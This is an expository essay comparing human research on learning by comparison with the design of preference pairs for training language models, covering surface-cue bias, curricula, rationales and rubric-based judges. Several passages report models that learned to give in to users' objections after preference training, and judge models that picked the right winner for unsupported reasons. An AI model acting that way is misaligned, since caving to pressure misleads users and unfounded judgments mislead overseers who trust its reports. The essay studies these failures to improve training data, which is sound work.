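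### When the writer predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple account of why fixed writers cause trouble. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, independently of each other. Only the preferred response has bullet points in 49% of pairs, and only the rejected one has them in 9%. Someone who picked the response with bullet points, and flipped a coin for the rest, would find the preferred response 70% of the time without reading a word. In general, this accuracy is

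$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_{\text{preferred}} - p_{\text{rejected}}\rvert,$$

where each $p$ is the rate at which one of the writers uses the cue. Nothing in the formula depends on the number of pairs, so a larger set has the same bias.

If many models write responses and a judge picks the winner of each pair, a given model wins some pairs and loses others. The gap in the formula then becomes an average in which opposite differences cancel. The average still won't reach zero for a cue that better models tend to share. If strong models generally write longer answers, the winning responses will still tend to be longer, even with many models in the pool.

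To test this, Curci and colleagues took a DPO set with responses from many models and labels from a judge, then replaced the responses with new ones from two Qwen3 models. Six small chat models all improved on average with the original set, but with the replacement, three got worse and the other three gained little or nothing. OLMo2-1B, the model for which developers built the original set, gained 4.8 points with it but lost 0.1 on average across replacements written by several pairs of models. Using more models to write the responses recovered some of the loss for most of the chat models, even when model size alone still determined the label.

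This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose fixed writers did as well as a judged pool for two larger students. Curci and colleagues used other students and never tested the pair of writers that had worked best, so the choice of models may explain the disagreement. Their students also learned the fixed-writer labels more easily than the judged ones, as we would expect if the writers' habits revealed which response was labeled better. But benchmark scores can't prove that the students relied on those habits.

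The formula also fits Huang and Goyal's finding that pairs written entirely by one model worked best and pairs with fixed writers worked worst. When one model writes both responses, there is no gap between writers.

### What remains of the visible difference

Structure-mapping theory predicts that people will learn from a difference that stands out when they align two cases. The OLMo 3 results show that in preference training, a model can learn from a difference that doesn't stand out. Someone could therefore align the two responses in every pair perfectly and still not foresee what a model will learn from the whole set.

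The signal may still have been visible. Blank and colleagues looked for agreement and for replies to objections, but the model may have picked up the habit from something else a reader could see, such as a more accommodating tone. Some of the objections were also orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so a model might give in more often because it had become better at following instructions. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

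Trainers need to check each pair for unintended differences as well as the intended one. Editing a response to make a near miss is safer than pairing two independent responses, because most of the text stays the same. But if an editor always improves bad responses, the editor's habits appear only in the preferred responses. The trainer can prevent this by having the same editor damage good responses in half the pairs, so that edited text is preferred and rejected equally often. Crome's causal pairs allow edits in both directions.

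### Starting with close comparisons

People also learn from series of comparisons, and the order can affect what they notice. In *Comparison and Categorization in the Development of Relational Similarity*, Kotovsky and Gentner (1996) studied how children come to recognize a pattern across different materials. *Modeling Learning via Progressive Alignment using Interim Generalizations* (Kandaswamy, Forbus and Gentner) describes the experiments. Children saw a row of shapes, such as a large circle between two small ones, and chose which of two other rows was more like it. One row had the same pattern, symmetry in this example, and the other had the same shapes as the first choice but in a different order.

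Four-year-olds chose the matching pattern 68% of the time when both rows varied in the same way, such as in size. They chose it only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when one row was symmetrical in size and the other in darkness.

In a second experiment, four-year-olds made eight easy choices, then eight harder ones that crossed between size and darkness. One group's easy choices included patterns in both size and darkness, while the other group's included only size. Nobody told the children whether they were right. The group that practiced on both dimensions did better on the harder choices. General practice can't explain this result, because both groups made the same number of easy choices. Kotovsky and Gentner call the process progressive alignment, in which close comparisons prepare a learner for more distant ones.

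Kandaswamy and colleagues reproduced the result with a program that uses the Structure-Mapping Engine. When two rows match well, the program stores what they have in common and uses it to ignore irrelevant details in later rows. It can also re-represent "darker than" and "bigger than" as "greater than" on two different scales. It solved every cross-dimension problem after practice on both dimensions, but only half after practice on size alone. These results show that the explanation could work, though the program learned faster and more uniformly than the children did.

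The effect may not extend to all materials. In *Judgments of Relational Similarity by 4-year-olds*, Hoshino found that practice within each dimension helped children when the materials were geometric figures but not when they were animations.

### When distant examples work better

A result in Thibaut and Witt (2023), *Children's generalization of novel names in comparison settings*, seems to favor distant comparisons from the start. They taught 201 children invented names for familiar things. A child might hear the name applied to one apple, to two apples, or to an apple and a cherry. The child then chose whether a Christmas ball, which looks like an apple, or another food had the same name. The food was either a banana (near) or a piece of meat (distant). The table shows how often children chose the item from the same category. "Chance" means that the result did not differ reliably from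 50%.

| Examples with the name | Age 4, near | Age 4, distant | Age 6, near | Age 6, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | 32% | 28% | Chance | Chance |
| Two apples | Chance | 34% | Chance | Chance |
| An apple and a cherry | 62% | Chance | 74% | 63% |

In a second experiment, which used names for relations such as "is the cutter for", results were again best when the examples were more distant and the test was near.

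These results don't contradict progressive alignment, because each child saw only one or two examples before choosing. A series that began with two apples and moved on to a cherry might have worked as well or better. The test also disadvantaged the children who saw two apples. Some of them may reasonably have learned the narrower category "apple", which includes neither a banana nor a Christmas ball.

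A set of pairs about accuracy could have the same problem. If every pair concerns the year of a historical event, nothing in the set shows that the lesson also applies to quotations or drug doses. The evidence from children suggests starting with pairs that are easy to match and then moving to more varied subjects, especially those the learner will face later.

### Mixing categories or studying them one at a time

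Examples can also be blocked, so that learners see all of one category together, or interleaved, so that they alternate between categories. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined results from 59 papers and 8,466 participants. In one experiment it describes, people studied six landscapes by each of 12 artists. They were later better at identifying new paintings by the artists whose work had been interleaved.

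The table gives the average effect of interleaving as Hedges' $g$, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. Positive numbers favor interleaving.

| Material | Effect of interleaving |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.34 |
| Expository texts | No reliable effect |
| Words | −0.39 |
| All materials | 0.42 |

The overall figure may be too high, because correcting for unpublished studies lowers it to 0.29. But when Brunmair and Richter checked each type of material separately, they found signs of missing studies only for artificial pictures.

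Paulo Carvalho and Robert Goldstone offer an explanation for this variety. They propose that people notice differences between categories when consecutive examples come from different categories, and similarities within a category when consecutive examples come from the same one. Interleaving should therefore help when the categories look alike, and blocking when members of the same category look different. In the meta-analysis, interleaving did help more when categories were similar to each other, but contrary to the second prediction, it also helped more when members of a category looked different.

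In studies that varied the delay between examples, interleaving had a strong effect when examples followed each other immediately (0.73) and no reliable effect when there was a pause (0.22). This supports the idea that interleaving helps because learners compare the examples directly.

Accurate and inaccurate replies can look almost identical, while accurate replies to different questions have little visible in common. This suggests that interleaving may help a person learn to judge replies, but this is uncertain because interleaving has shown no reliable effect for expository texts. A preference pair already puts a better and a worse response together. The meta-analysis compared ways of ordering categories, so it doesn't settle whether to also mix subjects and kinds of pair.

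### What to vary and what to keep the same

The Swedish educational psychologist Ference Marton developed variation theory, which treats a series of examples as a pattern of changes. According to the theory, learners can notice a feature only if they see it vary. A child who has only seen green things has no reason to notice that they are green. Marton distinguishes three patterns, which we can apply to the false-date example.

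| Pattern | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Only the feature that matters | The same reply with 1989 and with 1991 |
| Generalization | Everything except that feature | Accurate replies about different events, some long and some short |
| Fusion | Several features at once | Accurate and inaccurate replies that also vary in length and in whether they contradict the user |

Marton recommends starting with contrast, because learners can't recognize a feature as common to many cases until they have noticed it. But in experiments on same-kind pairs, four-year-olds learned what a bicycle and a tricycle have in common without seeing a counterexample, which suggests that starting with contrast isn't always necessary. The children probably already knew that some things are for riding and others aren't, so variation theory could explain their success by contrasts they had met earlier.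 This possibility makes the theory hard to test with familiar categories.

In preference training, Marton's contrast pattern corresponds to a near miss, and his generalization pattern to a tie, which teaches a model only what to ignore. Fusion matters more for a model than Marton's order suggests, because the balance of cues across the whole set determines which cues the model gives weight to.

### Easy pairs first

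Several methods train language models on easy preference pairs before hard ones, an approach called curriculum learning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one, Curri-DPO. A judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The model first trains on pairs of the best and worst responses, then on the best and third-best, and finally on the best and second-best. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the reference model in the DPO loss.

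Curri-DPO compares difficulty only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair about one question may be harder than a "hard" pair about another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead uses the model to place all pairs on one scale. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defines a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings and finds many difficult pairs in two popular datasets. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates the difficulty of the prompt from the difficulty of telling the responses apart, since a simple question can have two answers of nearly equal quality.

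For Kotovsky and Gentner, easy comparisons were between very similar cases, but most of these methods define "easy" quite differently. In Curri-DPO, the easiest pairs have the largest gap in quality, and the best and worst responses to a prompt probably also differ in length, layout and much else. Such a curriculum may begin with the pairs most likely to teach surface cues. A closer equivalent of progressive alignment would start with near misses on familiar questions, then move to less similar responses and a wider range of subjects.

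In the weighted-sum model, the order of the pairs doesn't affect the final weights if training continues on the whole set until the loss reaches its minimum. Real training usually stops long before that. Blank and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, with a step size that rose briefly and then shrank steadily to zero. On that schedule, the first half of the pairs receives about 72% of the total step size, so early pairs have more influence than late ones.

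Replacing the reference model between stages makes any preference for length learned in the first stage part of the new reference, and ties added later can't remove it. Ties should therefore be in the set from the first stage.

### A check to run before training

A trainer can check a set of pairs for surface cues with Curci and colleagues' measure. For each cue, the measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has more of that cue, counting ties as half. A share of one half means that the cue doesn't predict the label.

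We can try this on the four pairs about the Berlin Wall, entering the tie once in each direction at half weight. The second column adds four similar pairs in which the user gets the year right.

| Property | Four pairs, user wrong | Eight pairs, user wrong in half |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Contradicts the user more | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Longer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warmer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

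The first four pairs balance length and warmth, because the longer response is preferred once and rejected once, and so is the warmer one. But contradiction predicts the label exactly as well as accuracy does, so a learner can't tell from these pairs which of the two determines the label. The additional pairs separate them, and accuracy still predicts the label just as well.

A trainer should repeat the count for each subject. Suppose the share of pairs in which the preferred response has more lists is 0.75 in mathematics and 0.25 in ordinary conversation. If the two subjects are equally common, the overall share is 0.50, but a model that can recognize mathematics could still use lists to predict the label. The trainer should also allow for chance variation, which is larger in small subjects. With 400 pairs, any share between about 0.45 and 0.55 is compatible with perfect balance.

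The count also doesn't measure the size of each difference. If preferred responses are 200 words longer in half the pairs and 10 words shorter in the other half, the share is 0.50, but the average difference of 95 words would still produce mean bias. A share above one half isn't always a fault. Complete answers tend to be longer, so a trainer who discards pairs until length is balanced may lose good examples of completeness.

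Counting visible cues would not have caught the problem in OLMo 3, where preferred and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often. A trainer can also test the models that write the responses, for example by objecting to their correct answers, and avoid sets in which the model writing the preferred responses gives in much more often than the one writing the rejected responses. A small trial run is less useful for catching the problem. When Blank and colleagues trained a student on 10,000 of the pairs with fixed writers, it gave in 14% of the time, barely more than before. With 50,000 pairs, it gave in 27% of the time.

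## What classroom experiments say about guiding a comparison

After choosing two good cases, a teacher still has to decide whether students should look for similarities, differences or both, and whether they should hear the general principle before they compare, afterwards or not at all. Most of the human experiments described so far tested people soon after a short task. Classroom studies show whether comparison also helps in ordinary lessons over several days, sometimes with a test weeks later.

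### How much comparison helps on average

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined the results of 336 tests of learning from 57 experiments. In each experiment, some people compared cases while others learned in a different way or had no lesson. People who compared cases scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on average than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. With a difference of that size, the average person who compared cases would outscore about 69% of the other group.

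The benefit depends heavily on what the other group did.

| What the other group did | Benefit of comparing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Studied a single case | 0.92 |
| Studied cases that did not all illustrate the same idea | 0.82 |
| Had no lesson | 0.69 |
| Had a traditional lesson | 0.49 |
| Studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 |

The last row is the fairest test of comparison because both groups saw the same cases, and it covers about 200 of the 336 tests. In the first row, people who compared two cases had also seen more relevant material than people who studied one.

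### Four conditions that went with more learning

The benefit varied more between studies than chance could explain. To find out why, Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 moderators, which are properties of the experiments that might affect the benefit. Four were consistently related to its size.

| Moderator | Condition | Benefit of comparing |
|---|---|---|
| What people looked for | Similarities | 0.68 |
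| | Similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| | Differences | −0.19 |
| When they learned the principle | After comparing | 1.18 |
| | Never | 0.47 |
| | Before comparing | 0.37 |
| What they were learning | To perceive something | 0.72 |
| | A concept | 0.54 |
| | A procedure | 0.40 |
| When they took the test | Immediately | 0.57 |
| | Later the same day | 0.44 |
| | On a later day | 0.22 |

Stating the principle beforehand did not differ significantly from never stating it, and the only reliable difference between types of content was between perception and procedures. The effect of delay is more troubling for teachers, since the benefit on a later day was less than half the immediate benefit.

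Alfieri and colleagues recommend having students look for similarities and then telling them the principle. Looking for similarities suits most of the studies in their sample, which taught a single concept or procedure and rarely tested whether students could tell two apart. For a lesson about telling things apart, they suggest starting with similarities and then moving to differences. A biology teacher might ask what a cactus and yeast have in common before asking why one is a plant and the other a fungus. This order fits Smith and Gentner's finding that people who listed similarities first were more likely to notice the difference between two kinds of feedback.

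### Why the moderators are weak evidence

The overall average comes from comparing groups within the same experiment. A moderator analysis compares one set of experiments with another, and the two sets may differ in subject matter, students and tests as well as in the property of interest.

The high figure of 1.18 for stating the principle afterwards comes from 29 tests. In all of them people also looked for similarities, so the data can't separate the two conditions. Alfieri and colleagues attribute all 29 tests to three experiments in one paper, *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998). Their list of studies marks four other experiments as sometimes stating the principle afterwards, so the count may be wrong, but the figure comes from very few studies either way.

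It's also unclear that those three experiments belong under "similarities", because Schwartz and Bransford describe their students as generating distinctions between cases. If we remove the 29 tests and count the rest equally, the benefit of looking for similarities falls from 0.68 to about 0.59. That is still twice the benefit of looking for both similarities and differences, so the advantage doesn't depend on this one paper. But the negative figure for looking only for differences comes from seven tests in one experiment, where many students knew neither of the methods they were comparing.

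Comparing results across studies can also miss a moderator's effect. Across studies, it made no difference whether the instructions pointed people to particular features or just asked them to compare. But in *Learning and transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson varied the amount of support within one experiment on negotiation training, and more support led to more transfer.

One possible reason for the conflict is that tests with general instructions used cases with irrelevant details more often (139 of 165) than tests with specific instructions did (68 of 171). Such cases went with larger benefits overall (0.60 against 0.34), which could have hidden an advantage of specific instructions.

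The list of moderators was unstable. *Aligning the Structural Components Across Learning Tasks of Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes and Schunn, 2011) reported results from the same number of experiments and tests but listed a fifth consistent moderator, which was whether people received a list of the important features of at least one case. The 2013 list did not include it. A teacher who wants to know when to state the principle therefore needs experiments that vary the timing directly.

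### Finding a pattern before hearing the principle

Schwartz and Bransford's experiments used contrasting cases, which are small sets of cases that a teacher chooses so their differences bring out the features that matter. The idea came from research on perception. In one early experiment they describe, adults had to learn the names of letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. Some first spent 12 minutes copying the letters, and others spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other. The adults who contrasted the letters then learned the names faster, while those who copied them did no better than adults who had no preparation.

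Schwartz and Bransford thought that students can miss the point of a lecture while believing they understand it, because they haven't noticed the relevant distinctions. Similarly, a novice who reads that a dressmaker cut some cloth with scissors will understand the sentence but won't picture the right scissors. An expert knows that a dressmaker's shears have one larger finger hole and a blade that can rest on the table. Contrasting cases should prepare students for a lecture by making the distinctions visible, and the lecture can then explain why they matter.

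Three studies tested this with college students in psychology courses. The cases were simplified designs and results from classic memory experiments, such as one on how people remember a story about a visit to the doctor. Students analyzed the cases and then heard a lecture or read a text about the principles. About a week later, they predicted the results of a new experiment.

These students made more accurate predictions than each of three other groups:

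- students who read about the distinctions between the cases and then heard the lecture
- students who summarized a relevant text and then heard the lecture
- students who analyzed the cases twice but heard no lecture.

The third group's results show that analyzing the cases was not enough without an explanation. Alfieri and colleagues calculate benefits of 1.71, 1.77 and 1.46 standard deviations for the three studies. These effects are very large, but each group had only 12 to 24 students, and the confidence interval for the third study runs from 0.62 to 2.31.

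The psychologist John Sweller objected that experiments of this kind had changed several things at once, so the benefit could have come from the specially designed cases, the timing of the explanation or both. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues responded in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (2011) by giving every student the same cases.

In one experiment, 128 eighth graders learned about density from a worksheet about three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes and packed both equally tightly. The first company, for example, always put one clown in each compartment. The worksheet also included something close to a near miss, a pair of buses from different companies that carried the same number of clowns but differed in size. Comparing them should help a student see that the number of clowns alone doesn't determine how crowded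 a bus is.

One group first read an explanation of density, with the formula and a worked example, and then calculated the density for each company. The other group had to invent a "crowdedness index" that used the same procedure for every company, and learned the standard formula only afterwards. Further lessons covered density and speed in the same two ways.

The day after the clown lesson, before any more teaching, students redrew the worksheet from memory. The researchers checked whether the two buses in each pair had the same ratio of clowns to compartments. The numbers didn't have to match the original. The researchers also counted superficial details, such as the clowns' features and the buses' wheels.

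Both groups later did equally well on word problems that required the formulas. But the students who had invented an index learned the ratio structure better and more often applied ratios to an unfamiliar topic, the stiffness of springs. According to AAALab's *Inventive Learning*, a page from Schwartz's laboratory, this transfer test came several weeks later. In a second experiment with 120 students, inventing helped both low and high achievers.

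In *Missed in Plain Sight*, a talk about this work, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues suggest that students attend to what the teacher has told them and so fail to see what the teacher is talking about. A student who knows the formula can divide the number of clowns by the number of compartments, get every answer right and never notice that a company's two buses have the same ratio. Only the drawings and the unfamiliar problems revealed this gap, because students could solve the word problems with the same routine.

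The experiment answers Sweller's objection about the cases, but its two groups differed in their task as well as in the timing of the explanation. One group looked for a general rule, while the other applied a rule it already had. A teacher who only moved the explanation to the end of a lesson, without asking students to find a rule that fits every case, might not get the same benefit.

In *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, Roelle and Berthold point out that a simple prompt to compare complex cases may not be enough for learners to detect the relevant similarities and differences.

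### Two solutions to one equation

The classroom exercise that most resembles a preference pair asks students to compare two solutions to the same problem. In an example from Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, in *How can cognitive science research help improve education?*, two imaginary students, Mandy and Erica, solve the equation

$$5(y+1) = 3(y+1) + 8.$$

Mandy multiplies out both brackets, combines terms and reaches $y = 3$ in five steps. Erica treats $(y+1)$ as a single quantity, subtracts $3(y+1)$ from both sides to get $2(y+1) = 8$, and finishes in three steps. Students see the two solutions side by side and are asked why Mandy and Erica got the same answer and why someone might choose Erica's way. In the version without comparison, the two methods appear on separate pages, each with a question about that method alone.

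*The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviews a series of experiments by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star that used such worksheets. Students worked with a partner for two or three lessons. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of students to conditions within the same classroom, so differences between teachers could not explain the results. Every student also received the same direct instruction at the end.

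The tests measured whether students could solve problems, understood the concepts, and were flexible, meaning they knew several methods and could choose a suitable one.

| Students and topic | Alternative to comparing methods | Result for students who compared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 70 seventh graders, equations (2007) | Studying examples one at a time | More flexible and better at solving; no difference in concepts |
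| 157 fifth and sixth graders, estimation (2009) | Studying examples one at a time | More flexible; those with above-average prior knowledge kept more of their conceptual gains |
| 162 seventh and eighth graders, equations (2009) | Comparing two problems solved in the same or a similar way | More flexible and better on concepts; no difference in solving |

The benefits were modest. When Alfieri and colleagues averaged all the measures in each experiment, they found average effects of 0.25 in the first and 0.23 in the second, neither reliably above zero. Flexibility improved most consistently, which isn't surprising because a lesson on choosing between methods gives students direct practice in the skill that a flexibility test measures.

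In the third experiment, some students compared two equations that differed only in their numbers and letters and were solved by the same method. These are same-kind pairs, like the two stories about converging forces that helped people solve the tumor problem. But students who compared two methods for solving one equation learned more about concepts.

One explanation is that a multistep procedure is harder to extract from two examples than a single idea like converging forces. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe five experiments by Stephen Reed and others in which comparing two algebra word problems didn't help college students learn or transfer the solution. The students often named similarities too general or superficial to be useful, which suggests that a same-kind pair teaches a shared structure only if learners can identify it.

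Same-topic pairs that are easy to confuse have done better. Esther Ziegler and Elsbeth Stern had middle school students compare examples such as

$$xy + xy + xy = 3xy \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy \cdot xy \cdot xy = x^3y^3.$$

The two left-hand sides differ only in the operation, much as the two replies about the Berlin Wall differ only in the year. Students who compared such examples learned more than students who studied all the addition examples before the multiplication ones. A researcher also explained the distinction to the students who compared examples, or the materials prompted them to explain it themselves.

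### When students know neither method

In the equation experiments just described, most students already knew one of the two methods, so they could understand the new method by matching its steps to those of the familiar one. In a 2009 experiment, Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin tested what happens without this advantage by studying 236 seventh and eighth graders who had little experience with equations.

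The result depended on whether students had tried to use algebra on a test before the lessons. Those who had tried it learned more by comparing methods than by studying them one at a time. When students who hadn't tried it compared methods, they did worse on solving problems, understanding concepts and using methods flexibly, and they completed less of the worksheet. General achievement in mathematics didn't change the effect of comparison, so knowledge of one of the methods seems to have been the important factor.

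In their meta-analysis, Alfieri and colleagues give this study an average benefit of −0.10 for comparison, which hides two opposite results. They also found no consistent effect of experience across studies, so a teacher relying on the meta-analysis would have missed a condition that reversed the effect of comparison within a single experiment.

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that comparing two unfamiliar methods puts too much strain on working memory. To reduce this strain, they ran a 2012 experiment with 198 eighth graders in which the lessons covered fewer problem types, used fewer examples and lasted 30 minutes longer in total than in their earlier experiment. This time, comparing methods made students more flexible than studying them one at a time, regardless of prior knowledge, and the advantage was still there a month later. The two groups did about equally well at solving problems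 and understanding concepts. These results suggest that a slower pace helps beginners, though the researchers changed several things between the two experiments and didn't compare the paces directly.

The 2012 experiment also tested teaching one method on the first day and comparing it with others on the second. Students taught this way learned the least of the three groups. One day may have been too short for them to become familiar with the first method, or the delay may have left too little time for the other methods. The researchers suggest introducing several methods early, one at a time, and comparing them later.

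This complicates the advice to let students discover a pattern before hearing the principle. The clown experiment showed that beginners can learn from unfamiliar cases, but its worksheet was simple enough for a student to take in at a glance. Finding a pattern in a page of unfamiliar algebra is much harder.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

Mandy and Erica both got the right answer, whereas the rejected response in a preference pair is often wrong. In 2012 Kelley Durkin and Rittle-Johnson tested pairs that included a wrong answer with fourth and fifth graders who were learning about the size of decimals. Some students compared a correct strategy with an incorrect one, and others compared two correct strategies. The students who saw an incorrect strategy gained more on both concepts and procedures. Both groups made comparisons, so comparison alone doesn't explain the difference,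 and the result supports including a wrong answer.

A similar finding about geometry is harder to interpret. Students learned more about the altitude of a triangle, the perpendicular line from a corner to the opposite side, when they compared lines that were altitudes with lines that weren't. But the control group never saw a line that wasn't an altitude. As Rittle-Johnson and colleagues point out, the benefit could have come from seeing counterexamples rather than from comparing them with altitudes.

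Studying wrong answers has a small benefit on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared learning from examples containing errors with learning from correct examples or from solving problems. Examples with errors improved learning by 0.136 standard deviations, which means the average student who studied them would outscore about 55% of students who didn't, where 50% would mean no benefit.

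The benefit was larger when students received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Explanation is another moderator, so this finding has the same weaknesses as those about the moderators for comparison. But it fits the direct evidence. Schwartz and Bransford's students needed a lecture after the cases, and the students who compared addition with multiplication received either an explanation or a prompt to produce one.

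UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for university teachers, describes a 2025 review in which Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reached similar conclusions from 40 studies. Students can learn from errors both what to do and what not to do, but how much they benefit depends on their support, their prior knowledge and the complexity of the task. The summary recommends questions such as "Why is this step wrong?" and advises teachers not to overwhelm beginners.

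A standard preference pair marks one response as worse without explaining what is wrong with it, and students benefited least from errors when they got no such explanation. For a person, the near miss about the Berlin Wall partly makes up for this by leaving only one visible difference. But a student who thinks the Wall fell in 1991 may still need a sentence of explanation to know whether the teacher is correcting the date or objecting to agreement with the questioner.

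### A year of algebra lessons

Researchers designed and ran most of the lessons described so far. To find out whether ordinary teachers could get similar results, Star, Rittle-Johnson and others prepared 141 pairs of worked examples to supplement a year of algebra. There were four kinds of pair:

| Question on the worksheet | What students compared |
|---|---|
| Which is better? | Two correct methods, one of them easier or more efficient for the problem |
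| Which is correct? | A correct method and an incorrect one |
| Why does it work? | Two correct methods, one of which makes the reason behind the other clearer |
| How do they differ? | Two related problems whose answers reveal a concept |

On each worksheet, students first made sure they understood each example, then compared the two, and finally answered a question about the lesson they should draw. In pilot lessons, some teachers skipped the final question or handled it poorly, so the researchers added a page that stated the main point.

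They randomly assigned 141 teachers either to use these materials once or twice a week or to teach as usual. Many teachers left before the school year began, often because their schools no longer needed them to teach the course. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that 76 remained, but their group sizes, 39 with the materials and 29 without, add up to 68. The teachers who received the materials also attended 35 hours of training.

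At the end of the year, students whose teachers had the materials knew no more algebra than the others. This null result is weak evidence about comparison itself, because the teachers rarely used the materials. On average, teachers used them in 19 of the year's 180 lessons, for about 140 minutes in total. Eighteen percent never reported using them, and another large group used them five times or fewer. In videos of lessons with the worksheets, teachers mostly followed the intended method.

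The researchers also estimated whether students learned more when teachers used the materials for longer. Teachers who chose to use them more may have differed from the others in many ways, so the researchers used a statistical method intended to correct for this. More use was related to better performance in solving equations and other procedures, but it had no reliable effect on concepts, flexibility or a standardized algebra test. The result for flexibility is surprising, because that was the outcome that comparing methods had improved most consistently in the short experiments.

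In a second trial, the researchers gave teachers more help. They matched materials to each teacher's curriculum, offered training during the year and gave individual feedback on lessons. They also introduced a fixed discussion routine in which students thought about a question alone, talked it over with a partner and wrote down their ideas before the whole class discussed it. In a 2020 review, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues reported that teachers used comparison more often and more skillfully than in the first trial. Preliminary results suggested that their students learned more than the control group, as measured by tests the researchers had designed.

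Those results were unpublished at the time, and tests designed by the researchers may favor the skills their materials teach. The trial also combined so many kinds of support that it couldn't show which ones mattered. In *How structure-mapping can improve K-12 education* (2026), Mix and Gentner recommend six practices for using comparison in schools, but they know of no classroom study that directly tests whether following them improves learning.

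## Giving a model the reason along with the pair

A trainer can attach an explanation to a preference pair, as a teacher might when correcting a student. For the near miss about the Berlin Wall, it might read: "The first reply is better because the Wall fell in 1989." A person who read that would know the lesson isn't "contradict the user". Whether it would also keep a model from learning that lesson depends on how the trainer uses the explanation in training.

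### Putting the reason in the loss or the prompt

The most direct method attaches a written reason to every pair. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) treats the label and the reason $r$ as one joint outcome that training should make probable. Taking the negative logarithm splits this into two terms:

$$-\log p(y_w \succ y_l,\, r \mid x) = -\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \;-\; \log p(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

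The first term is the DPO loss. The second trains the language model to produce the written reason when asked why the preferred response is better.

Because the first term hasn't changed, a difference in length affects the weights as much as before. The second term can help only indirectly, if learning to write "because the Wall fell in 1989" makes accuracy more prominent in the representations that both tasks share. The model might instead learn to explain preferences as a separate skill.

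*MM-RLHF* (2025), which concerns models that process images as well as text, ties the reason more closely to the score. Its reward model writes a critique of a response, then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The loss has one term for the critiques and another for the scores. A critique that points out the wrong date gives the scorer a better basis for its score than length, but the scorer also receives the response and can still use the response's length.

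A trainer can also put the reason in the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on responses with an unwanted trait, using prompts that asked for that trait. When later prompted without the request, the models showed less of the trait than after ordinary training. The suggested explanation is that the request already makes the trait likely, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Only prompts whose meaning fitted the trait worked, and the models still showed some of the trait without them.

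By the same logic, a trainer whose preferred replies are mostly long could add "Answer at length" to their prompts. It's unclear whether this would work with DPO, because the explanation depends on likely responses producing small updates, as they do in imitation. In DPO, the shifts in both responses' probabilities start at zero whatever the prompt, so the first update is not scaled down.

### Rubrics drawn from a comparison

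A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a language model compares the preferred and rejected responses and writes a rubric based on their differences. The researchers keep the rubric only if a model that judges by it picks the response people preferred. In *CDRRM* (2026), a model first writes a profile of each response, then writes a rubric that explains how the profiles differ.

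Checking a rubric against the label removes rubrics that contradict it, but not rubrics based on surface cues. "Prefer the more detailed response" would pass whenever the longer response had won. (The causal rubrics of Srivastava and colleagues have a different job, which is to determine what to edit.)

In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to keep such cues out of the rubric. Their reward model lists the differences between two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. It turns the material differences into a rubric, judges both responses by it, and then picks a winner. For the Berlin Wall pair where everything differs, it should mark the year as material and the greeting and bullet points as immaterial.

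A larger model produced training examples by going through the same steps without knowing the label. It wrote the rubric from only the prompt and the list of differences, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a response it already favored. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the model picks the right winner and 0 otherwise, and the second measures how well its differences and criteria match verified ones, so a right verdict with irrelevant reasons gets almost no reward.

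The version with 8 billion parameters averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% for the best rival that also writes out its reasoning. It did especially well on the chat part of RM-Bench, which penalizes judges swayed by style (73.1%, against 69.8% for the best rival). On RewardBench's easier chat questions it scored 89.4%, below nearly all its rivals. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of listing differences. The instructions also define "material" in advance as affecting facts, reasoning or explicit requirements, so the trainer still has to know what the intended feature is.

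### The right winner for the wrong reason

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often models that judge pairs give the same reasons as people. They split experts' written explanations into separate points, then had 19 models list their own reasons before choosing a winner. A model's "rationale consistency" is the share of the experts' points that its reasons match, where each reason can match only one point.

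In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the response that the experts preferred. The rationale from o3, the larger model, matched three of the experts' four points and mentioned that the other response broke the limit and left out the name. The rationale from o3-mini matched none of the points. It listed the emojis and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, but the model hadn't checked the count. Across the benchmark, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

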